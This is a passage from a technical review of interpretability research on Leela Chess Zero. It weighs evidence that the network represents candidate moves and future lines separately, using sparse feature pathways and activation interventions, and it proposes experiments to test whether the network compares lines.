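Cruz notes that the probabilities of the two first moves differ by a non-negligible amount in half to two thirds of the dataset's puzzles, which he thinks may explain why some of the effects are small. Each move has a probability of at least 30%, so the largest possible gap is 70% against 30%. Sorting the puzzles by this gap would give a first indication of what happens as one move becomes less likely. If B3's square matters as much at 30% as at 45%, the network probably does not stop representing a line as soon as another one looks better. If the effect shrinks quickly as the gap grows, it would be specific to near-ties.

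B is still a serious candidate even where the gap in this dataset is widest, so the experiment cannot show whether the network encodes what would follow a move it has clearly rejected.

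## Does each candidate move have its own computation inside the network?

Patching and ablation experiments usually start with a square or an attention head chosen in advance. Lin and colleagues start with a candidate move and search the whole network for anything that affects its probability. They can do this for both the network's first and second choices, then check how much the results overlap. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. There is fairly good evidence for separate computations, though it is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and much less evidence for separate lines of future moves.

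Their network, BT4, has 191.3 million parameters and 15 layers with 32 attention heads each. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, its policy is 91 Elo points stronger than BT3's, a model with the same dimensions as the network in the 2024 study. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on Lichess puzzles and measured an accuracy of 99.6% for mates in one, 97.0% for mates in two and 70.7% for mates in five.

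### Splitting each layer into features

Each layer of the network has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information on each square separately. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore train *sparse replacement layers*, which imitate the output of each part using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time.

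For the MLP, the replacement is a *transcoder*. It takes the vector x on a square and computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where Top-K keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. In this case there are 16,384 features per layer, and K is 30. Because so few features can be active, training favours ones with a single recognisable meaning.

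For attention, they use *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa), with the same number of features and the same limit. Each Lorsa feature has its own attention pattern and carries a single number. Its activation on square i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

where A_ij is the attention weight from square i to square j, and w · x_j is the number that the feature reads from square j. Since the activation is a sum over squares, the experimenter can see how much each square contributed to it.

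The researchers interpret a feature by looking at the squares where it is most active, writing a rule and testing that rule on other positions. One first-layer feature is active only on enemy knights. Features for tactics fit their rules less well. One, which they call a checkmate target for the player's queen or rook, has a precision of 64.5%, the share of its activations that fit the rule. The rule requires only that a queen or rook could give *check* on the square, so the test does not show that the feature detects mate.

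The replacement layers are also imperfect copies. Each explains more than 60% of the variance in the output it imitates. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, which matters because only attention can carry information about a future move from one square to another. If the network encodes a rejected line in the part that the replacement layers miss, this method will not find it.

### Building a pathway for one move

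A *reasoning pathway* is a graph of the features that influence one chosen move. Building it starts with an ordinary pass through the network, in which up to 30 features are active on each of 64 squares, in both parts of all 15 layers. That makes as many as 57,600 activations. To test one of them, the experimenter changes the network's activations h at that point to

h′ = h + α · a · w

where a is the feature's activation and w is the direction in which it writes. With α = −1, this subtracts the feature's contribution. The rest of the original network then runs as usual, and the change in the chosen move's probability is the feature's effect.

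Lin and colleagues keep the features with the largest effects (200 in the case study below) and then test the connections between them. They suppress an earlier feature, which changes the activation of a later one from a to a′, and draw a connection if the size of the effect, (a′ − a)/a, exceeds 10%. When they varied α between −2 and 2, the probability changed almost in proportion, so the choice of α = −1 probably matters little.

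The interventions take place in the original network, so imperfections in the replacement layers do not invalidate the measured effects. But any effect measured after the softmax, such as a change in a move's probability, also depends on the other moves.

### A mate in one that the network does not choose

The main example is a position where White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7, which is also check. It gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Because the position has three serious candidates, it is useful for studying what a move's score depends on.

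The queen can safely move next to the black king because White's bishop on d3 protects h7. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry this information from d3 to h7. When they cut the connection in all three, the probability of mate fell from 28.75% to 23.35%, a log odds reduction of only 0.28. They attribute the small effect to other features with a similar function. A stronger intervention, with α = −2, lowered the probability to 0.7%. But that setting subtracts twice the features' contribution, which pushes the network towards the opposite signal, so the result does not measure how much the move normally depends on them.

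The mate also works because a black knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from taking the queen. A first-layer feature that marks squares an enemy rook covers along its rank is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as though the rook protected the pawn, reduced the probability of mate to 9.32%. It also switched off several later features on h7, including one for queen checks near the enemy king with support along a diagonal. This is a good demonstration that the network uses the rook's coverage, because the intervention falsely marks one specific square as covered and the probability of mate falls as expected.

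The third finding concerns White's pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate. Removing the pawn makes the mate the network's top choice, with a probability of 91.7%. Suppressing the first-layer feature that detects the pawn, while leaving it on the board, has nearly the same effect. The table gives each move's probability, with its score before the softmax in brackets.

| First move | Original position | g2 pawn removed | Feature for the g2 pawn suppressed |
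|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% (2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 1.20% (−0.79) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.61% (−1.42) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

The scores separate real changes from side effects of the softmax. When the pawn disappears, the mate's score rises by 1.55, which alone would raise its probability from 28.8% to about 66%. The rest of the gain comes from the two rival moves, whose scores fall by 4.55 and 3.37.

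A single feature that detects a pawn on g2 therefore lowers the score of one candidate and raises the scores of the other two. Even if each move has its own computation, all three computations share at least one important input.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to "defensive fixation". The pawn protects White's queen on h3, so the network evaluates its position as secure and is less likely to find a forced win. Similarly, Sandmann and colleagues found that a bias toward safe play leads a related network to pass over mates.

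The intermediate steps of this explanation are weak, though. Suppressing the pawn feature reduces a "queen exchange" feature on h3 by 37%, but steering the queen exchange feature directly, with α = −2, raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points. It also made the queen capture on d7 slightly more likely, whereas suppressing the pawn feature nearly eliminates that capture. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore travel by some other route. The pawn's influence may also be partly justified, because without the pawn the queen on h3 has no protection, so the pawn capture on g7, which leaves the queen there, could really be a worse move.

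### How much do two pathways share?

Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the network's top two moves in many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and computed the *path overlap*, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share k features, the overlap is k/(200 − k), so an overlap of 7.05% means the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features.

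They sorted positions by the gap between the probabilities of the top two moves.

| Positions | Gap between the top two moves | Mean path overlap | Shared features out of 100 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | At least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Uncertain | At most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Same source square | Not a criterion | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | – | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

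The two moves depend on largely different features, though they share far more than they would by chance. Even when the same piece makes both moves, about three quarters of the features on each list do not appear on the other.

The random baseline is of limited use. Most active features have little effect on any move, so two lists of influential features would overlap more than two random lists even if the moves had nothing special in common. It is also unclear what counts as the same feature. In Lin and colleagues' notation, a feature on h7 and the same feature on g7 are two instances. If the overlap counts instances, the network could use one mechanism for both moves, such as a feature for squares the queen can attack, and the lists would still differ. Low overlap would then mean that the network uses different information about the board for each move, possibly through the same mechanism.

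Measuring effects on probability causes a more serious problem. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the scores of both A and B. Removing it lowers both scores, but the softmax cancels part of the effect on their probabilities. The table compares this feature with one that raises only B's score.

| Starting probabilities of A, B and the rest | B after losing a feature that adds 1 to B only | B after losing a feature that adds 1 to both A and B |
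|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 23.1% | 38.4% |
| 95%, 3%, 2% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

In the first position, the shared feature seems less than a third as influential as the exclusive one, although it contributes just as much to B's score. In the second, it seems nearly twenty times less influential. Shared features will therefore often fall outside B's top 100, especially when the network is confident. The measured overlap is also lowest when the network is confident, so part of the difference between 1.63% and 8.39% may come from how overlap is measured.

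This argument assumes that the ranking measures how far a move's probability *falls* when a feature is removed. If it measured the size of the change in either direction, the bias would be reversed, because removing a feature that supports only A raises B's probability, so features that support A would rank high on both lists. The low overlaps make such a ranking unlikely. Measuring effects on each move's score before the softmax would avoid both biases.

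This method is also poorly suited to studying the second move in confident positions, where the gap of at least 80 percentage points limits that move's probability to 10%. Lin and colleagues write that they mainly study moves above 25% because less likely ones are more prone to noise. Noise in the feature ranking would itself reduce the overlap by replacing some shared features with arbitrary ones.

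### Do the features of one move affect those of the other?

The pathways for two moves could share few features and still influence each other. *Path cohesion* is the average change in a later feature when an earlier feature in the same pathway is suppressed, as a percentage of the later feature's activation. *Path coupling* is the same average for pairs with one feature in each pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

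This is stronger evidence of separation than the overlap, because it measures effects on features inside the network, before the softmax. It agrees with Cruz's finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that one attention head carries information about two lines separately.

There are still three reasons to be cautious about the two figures. First, the lists come from the ranking by probability, which tends to leave out features that support both moves, and the pathways are most likely to interact through those features. Second, the effects are relative to the later feature's original activation, so a few features that were barely active at first can strongly influence the average. Third, a pathway's features tend to lie on the same few squares. Information on a square passes directly from one layer to the next, so features on the same square would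 affect each other more than features on different squares, whatever the network is computing.

### What the policy head would produce anyway

Lin and colleagues link the separation to the design of the policy head. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a version in which a move's score depends only on the final activations at its source and target squares. The network from the 2024 study also scores moves this way.

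If A and B have no square in common, no square's activations at the end of the network can support both moves. The same would be true of a network that chose moves by memorised patterns or had random weights. The network's design also explains why overlap is higher when both moves start from the same square, since both scores then depend on that square's activations.

Lin and colleagues measured the share of features' total effect that comes from a move's two squares in 1,000 random positions. This share rises from layer to layer and approaches 100% by the last, where the head's design makes that result inevitable. The rise in the earlier layers is more interesting, because the network could in principle move information to those squares only in the late layers.

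The design therefore guarantees separation only at the end. Before that, a network could build one common assessment of the position, for example that the black king is weak, and pass it to the squares of every attacking move. Whether BT4 does this depends on how much the pathways share in the early and middle layers. The published overlaps combine all the layers into one figure per group, so we can't tell from them whether BT4 keeps candidate moves separate throughout or separates them only in the late layers. Measuring the overlap at each layer, in both BT4 and a copy with random weights, would show how much of the separation comes from training.

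### Separate candidates are not yet separate lines

Suppose White can take an undefended bishop with a rook or an undefended knight with a queen. Scoring the rook capture requires information about where the rook and bishop are, whether anything stands between them and whether Black protects the bishop. Scoring the queen capture requires the same information about the queen and knight. The two pathways in the network would have little in common and low coupling, even though neither includes a move beyond the first.

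Separate pathways are therefore compatible with all four hypotheses, including no look-ahead. They would be evidence of separate *lines* only if A's pathway contained information about A3 and B's pathway contained information about B3. Overlap, cohesion and coupling cannot show this because they do not depend on what the features mean.

Most of the features with known meanings describe facts about the current board, such as where a piece stands, where it can move and what it protects. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar set of features on a network that predicts human moves, and many of those match tactical motifs such as forks and pins, which are also visible on the current board. They call their results preliminary and write that understanding how attention supports planning will take deeper analysis.

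Such facts can be enough to identify the mate on h7. A human player might consider Black's replies one by one and find that neither the king nor the rook can take the queen. The features Lin and colleagues identified rule out both captures without representing any reply, because the bishop already protects h7 and the knight already blocks the rook. The line also ends with the first move, so this pathway could not contain a later one.

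A better example is a position with the same combination as Jenner and colleagues' knight puzzle. BT4 finds the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway for this move includes features on g6 that represent the h7 pawn's coverage of that square, and a cluster of features on h4 that represent an attack by the rook. Attention features in the last layer, among others, carry the information from h4 to g6.

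This confirms the main result of the 2024 study in a larger network and with a different method. Here, the pawn's ability to capture on g6 is also one of the influences on the knight move, whereas disturbing squares of the opponent's reply had little effect in the earlier experiments. But before anyone moves, the pawn already covers g6 and a rook on d4 can already go to h4. The rook move is mate only after the capture has opened the h-file, and Lin and colleagues describe the two groups of features as active at the same time, without reporting that one depends on the other. If suppressing the features for the pawn's capture also weakened the cluster on h4, that would suggest the network connects the moves in order.

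The example also covers only the move that the network plays. It doesn't include a second pathway from the same position with its own third move, so it provides no evidence about lines the network rejects.

In two further cases, the network chooses a move that stops a mate. In one, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and the network brings a knight across to defend the square. In the other, it chooses a queen check on c4 that also stops a mate by Black's queen. Lin and colleagues identify features for the opponent's threat in both pathways. The threatened move is the second move of every line in which White ignores the threat, so the network holds information about the way many rejected lines would end. But that information isn't tied to any particular candidate move. A single mark on h7 can count in favour of any move that defends the square, without the network following what happens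 after each of the other moves.

The most complex case is a sacrifice on e5, to which BT4 gives a probability of 42.7%. Lin and colleagues interpret its pathway as including an open file for a rook, a later queen check on f7, the development of a bishop and a likely reply by Black's queen. If this reading is right, the network takes several continuations into account, all following the same first move. The interpretation relies heavily on how people label features, and Lin and colleagues do not report interventions for this position like those on the h7 mate.

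The same method could test directly for separate lines. Cruz's positions with two nearly equal first moves, A and B, have a labelled third move for each line. An experimenter could build both pathways in such a position and check whether B's pathway has features on the destination square of line B's third move that describe the piece that would land there. If suppressing those features lowered B's score before the softmax and left A's unchanged, BT4 would have parallel lines and not just parallel candidate moves.

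### Features from good and bad continuations

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looks for features of rejected lines in older, convolutional Leela networks by playing those lines out. For each starting position, he samples an optimal and a suboptimal continuation and runs the network on positions from both. He then joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position from each continuation, which gives one vector per continuation.

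A *sparse autoencoder* breaks these vectors down into features, much as a transcoder does, except that it reconstructs its own input. Poupart divides the features into a common group c, meant to describe the shared starting position, and a differentiating group d, meant to describe what is special about each continuation. With + for the good continuation and − for the bad, training adds the penalty

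‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term is small when the common features are the same for both continuations. The second term multiplies the differentiating features pair by pair, so it is small when no feature in d is active for both continuations.

If this worked well, a probe should be able to tell from the differentiating features which continuation a position came from. A probe using them reached a precision of 57.5% and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.566. The F1 score was 0.537 with the common features and 0.578 with all of them. If the two kinds of continuation are equally common, guessing would give about 0.5, so the features barely distinguish good lines from bad. Poupart writes that the common features do better, but in his table they do worse.

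He also found features that act as look-up tables. One is active on almost every square for a particular continuation and inactive in another position he shows. Others always respond to the same square. A few features he presents seem to concern piece safety or threats by a rook, but he chose these examples by hand.

Even with much better scores, this experiment could not show that the network looks ahead along a rejected line, because the network receives the later position as an input and its activations therefore contain information about that position. Poupart's features could still be useful if a probe trained to predict them from the starting position alone could predict those of the bad continuation as well as those of the good one.

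## Does the network compare the lines it represents?

Leela's policy network could encode the third moves on two lines, A3 and B3, in a single pass without searching. Search also requires computing an outcome for each line, such as a mate or a lost queen, and choosing between the first moves, A and B, based on both outcomes. A network could instead add the same bonus to any first move with a promising follow-up, without distinguishing a follow-up that is mate from one that is only check.

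*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The paper counts a network as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Cruz's positions with two nearly equal first moves give some evidence that Leela represents a second line and that this line influences its choice, since disturbing B3's square tends to hurt B. They give little evidence about whether Leela has evaluated how that line ends.

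### Where a comparison could take place

The policy network's softmax compares the scores of the first moves, so the network needs no special machinery to compare two outcomes. If move A's score reflects how A's line ends and move B's score reflects how B's line ends, the network chooses by outcome even if no information passes between the two lines. The weak coupling that Lin and colleagues measured between the computations for different moves is therefore compatible with search. It counts only against mechanisms in which one line suppresses the other inside the network.

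The Sokoban network has such a mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network stores its plan in certain channels of its internal state. Each of these channels corresponds to a direction, and a strong activation on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative form. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations inhibits the other.

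This shows that training can produce a comparison nobody programmed. But the Sokoban network runs its three layers three times for every move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it has time to revise a plan. Leela has only one pass through fifteen layers. The studies of Leela have not found paths that inhibit each other, but they mostly looked at single squares and heads, so they could have missed such paths.

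### Two routes to mate

The most direct evidence on how Leela combines two outcomes comes from a small trial that Jenner described to Filan in December 2024. The group set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. Both sequences end in much the same way, so the positions were simpler than the separate knight and rook mates that Filan had asked about. The group intervened on the first moves and looked at how the network evaluated the position.

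The evaluation stayed high when they blocked one move, but when they blocked both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects and no longer indicated a win. Jenner interpreted this as "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure", in which either route is enough to win.

Using the evaluation avoids the normalisation problem of move probabilities, because blocking one move doesn't automatically raise the estimated chance of winning. The table uses invented win probabilities to compare an "or" with two ways of adding up bonuses.

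| | Either route suffices | Each route adds to the win probability | Each route adds to the log odds of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| One route open | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Neither route open | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sum of the two separate falls | 0 points | 80 points | 20 points |
| Fall when both are blocked | 80 points | 80 points | 90 points |

If either route is enough on its own, blocking one should do no damage until the other is blocked too, which is close to what Jenner described. If each route instead contributes 40 percentage points, blocking one should do half the damage, and the falls from blocking each route separately should add up to the fall from blocking both. The trial is evidence against the contributions adding up this way.

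It counts less clearly against addition on the log odds scale. In the last column, the log odds of a win are −2.2 without either route, and each route adds 4.4. They are 2.2 (90%) with one route open and 6.6 (99.9%) with both. The evaluation stays high after one block only because probability cannot exceed 100%, so the second route can add only about 10 percentage points. Jenner did not say which scale the group used. Measuring in log odds would make the two accounts easy to distinguish, because simple addition predicts a fall of 4.4 when one route is blocked and 8.8 when both are, whereas an "or" predicts no fall when only one is blocked.

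The scale may also explain an apparent conflict with *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In one of Cruz's puzzles, a single first move leads to a choice of two mates, and both mating squares support that move. Their effects seem to add, whereas Jenner's trial looks like an "or". A network that adds bonuses in log odds could produce both results. However, Cruz's result concerns a move's score in a single puzzle and Jenner's concerns the evaluation in a few, so they may reflect different computations.

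Redundancy is another possible explanation. Networks often store the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect unless the others are removed too. Because the two sequences end so similarly, the network might have a single representation of the mate that it can reach from either first move, in which case it would have no separate outcomes to compare.

Even a real "or" wouldn't be a full comparison, because two mates are equally good and the network doesn't have to rank them. A better test would use lines with different outcomes. Suppose one line leads to mate and gives a win probability of 98%, another wins a piece and gives 85%, and the position is level at 50% without either. A network that takes the maximum should stay at 98% when the line that wins a piece is blocked, fall to 85% when the mate is blocked, and fall to 50% when both are blocked.

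Jenner called the trial something the group "tried once". It isn't in the paper or its appendices, and the group never ran it at scale, mainly because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles automatically. The trial fits Jenner's suspicion that Leela sometimes compares lines and is a reason to run a proper experiment, but it is weak evidence.

The trial also concerns the network's evaluation, not its choice of move, and the two can disagree. In some puzzles, the policy network finds the correct move at a middle layer but ends up choosing another. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gives a higher win probability after the correct move than after the chosen one. Those estimates come from separate passes with the move already on the board, so they don't show that the original pass represented both outcomes. They do show that the network can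 choose the worse move even when it is able to evaluate the better outcome more highly.

### Forwards from the first move, or backwards from the mate

Jenner sketches two look-ahead algorithms that start from different points. In the knight puzzle, one would start from the rook's mate on h4, look for a move that opens the h-file, and so raise the score of the knight move.

The other algorithm would start from the moves White can make now and score each one by how its follow-up turns out. This is closer to search because it evaluates every candidate, including those that turn out badly. Working backwards from attractive moves would find only lines that end well for White. If a tempting capture loses the queen two moves later, that line has no attractive final move to work backwards from.

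The published experiments fit both algorithms. Both have to move information from h4 to g6, the first to prepare the mate and the second to return the result. Both also need the rook heads to evaluate a rook on h4.

An experimenter could distinguish the algorithms by making the mate unreachable. This would mean moving the knight to a square from which it cannot reach g6, checking with an engine that White has no other way to open the h-file, and testing whether the activations still mark h4. If the network works backwards from the mate, some trace of the mate should remain even though White cannot reach it. If it works forwards from the available first moves, the mark should disappear because none of those moves leads to the mate. The test needs a probe that looks for h4 without being given a first move.

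The order of computation inside the network is a second source of evidence. If the network works forwards, the mark on h4 should depend on earlier information about the knight move, so disturbing that information in an early layer should weaken the mark. The 2024 patching results don't settle this, because they measure how each square affects the final move, not how one square affects another. It would also help to test whether the network encodes what happens after rejected moves that end badly, since only the forward algorithm would use that information.

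The answer could be a mixture. The Sokoban network extends its paths from both ends at once. Leela could similarly detect a promising mate and a promising first move in parallel and search for a connection between them.

### Is a line worth following on its own?

Some readers of the 2024 study have argued that look-ahead is of little use without comparison. No line is certain to be played, so the point of evaluating one is to decide whether to prefer it to another. By this argument, if the network never compared lines, training would have been unlikely to teach it to follow any.

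Others reply that many lines in chess are hard to interrupt. A player usually has to recapture a piece and always has to answer a check, so recognising a strong sequence can be useful even without comparing it with other lines. In the full engine, the search program compares lines, and the network only has to suggest moves that are likely to be good.

The reply is most convincing for forced mates. No outcome is better than mate, so a network that finds one can play it without evaluating any other line. The evidence of look-ahead is also strongest for mates, because the best-understood mechanism is active mainly in mating lines, where comparison is least necessary. That mechanism is L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move back to the 1st.

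A line that wins a knight may not be the best one, because another line may win a rook. The network could choose a move without comparing lines by using a fixed standard, such as playing any line that wins material. Or, as Jenner has suggested, it could fall back on a safe move when its one line fails. But it would then make systematic mistakes in positions with two good lines of different value, and such positions are common.

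Training would penalise these mistakes, because a move's share of the search's visits depends on how good the other moves are. If a second move also leads to a strong line, the first move's share should usually fall. Training therefore favours a network that approximates the comparison, whether by following the lines or by recognising patterns on the board.

### The opponent's replies

A search has to branch at the opponent's moves as well as the player's. The player chooses the best follow-up, but the opponent first chooses the reply that leaves the player worst off:

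value(A) = min over replies r of [ max over follow-ups f of value(A, r, f) ]

Suppose White sacrifices a knight and Black has two plausible replies. One allows mate and gives White a 95% chance of winning. The other leaves White a knight down with a 20% chance. The sacrifice is worth 20%, because Black can choose the second reply. A network that follows only the most likely reply might rate the sacrifice at 95%, and one that averages two equally likely replies would rate it at 57.5%.

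The 2024 study and Cruz both selected puzzles with one obvious reply, so the main datasets are skewed towards positions where these methods agree. Branching at the opponent's move is therefore essentially untested.

The choice of puzzles also affects how to interpret the weak results for the 2nd move. Jenner and colleagues point out that hiding the opponent's best reply shouldn't make the player's move look worse. If a move fails because of one strong reply, hiding that reply should make the move look better. The 2024 experiments could not show this because they measured only correct moves, which by definition have no such refutation. Rejected moves that lose to a single reply would be a much better test.

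Lin and colleagues ran nearly the reverse of this test. They made the network treat h7 as covered by Black's rook, and the queen's mating capture there became much less likely. A possible recapture therefore counts against a move, but the network can detect this single reply from the current board without comparing several replies.

The 2024 dataset may already contain some suitable positions, because its filter requires an obvious reply at the 2nd move but not at the 4th. This could be one reason why Cruz's probes are less accurate on the opponent's 4th move than on the player's 5th. If Black has several reasonable 4th moves and White answers them all in the same way, the 5th move is easier to predict. Sorting the longer puzzles by the number of plausible 4th moves would test this explanation and identify positions where the opponent has a real choice.

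### Tests that could detect a comparison

A researcher could test whether the network represents a follow-up for every candidate move by training the 2024 probe design on several first moves per position, not only the one the network chose. To make the labels, the researcher would play each candidate on the board and let the network choose the next two moves, the opponent's reply and then the follow-up. The probe would have to predict the follow-up's target square from the network's activations on the original position.

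The probe's accuracy on rejected moves would matter most, especially where A3 and B3 land on different squares. If it returns A3 when given B, it has only found the most prominent future square. It should also do better than a probe that receives a plain description of the board with the candidate move marked, because many follow-ups are obvious from the board alone.

A second probe could use the activations on the squares of A and B to predict which line leaves the player better off, with the value head's estimates at the end of each line as labels. Predicting the difference between the outcomes matters because a probe that predicts each one separately could do well just by detecting that the whole position is winning.

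Probes cannot show that the network uses the information they find, so the trial with two mates should be repeated on several hundred positions. In each position, an experimenter could disturb one line, then the other, then both, and measure the log odds of a win and each first move's score before the softmax. Disturbing two squares on the *same* line would help control for redundancy. The experimenter should report how many positions show the pattern as well as the average.

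These positions are now easier to find. Lichess deliberately excludes most positions with two mating first moves from its puzzles, but an engine can search ordinary games for them. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) already scores mating puzzles by crediting every move that preserves the mate, and the same check would identify positions with two such first moves.

They also report that BT4, the larger Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied, ranks the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it fails. The moves and outcomes of the lines it rejects in these puzzles are recorded. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further through self-play without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. In puzzles that only the retrained network solves, researchers could check whether the training changed what the network encodes about the winning line or only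 how much that line counts toward its choice of move.

The most informative experiment would compare positions where the player has two good follow-ups with positions where the opponent has two good replies. To find the second group, the experimenter could reverse the usual filter and select positions where Leela gives each of two replies a probability of at least 30%, and then gives one follow-up to each reply at least 70%, with the follow-ups on different squares. If the network searches, disturbing a follow-up should have opposite effects in the two groups. The win probabilities in the table are again invented.

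| Follow-ups left undisturbed | White can choose either follow-up | Black's reply decides which follow-up White needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% |
| One | 95% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

When White can choose, one good follow-up is enough, but when Black can choose, White needs an answer to both replies, so losing either answer ruins the first move. A network that only adds up bonuses would show the same pattern in both groups, as long as the positions start from similar evaluations and the bonuses are about the same size. Redundant copies of the same information could produce the pattern in the middle column but not the one in the right-hand column.
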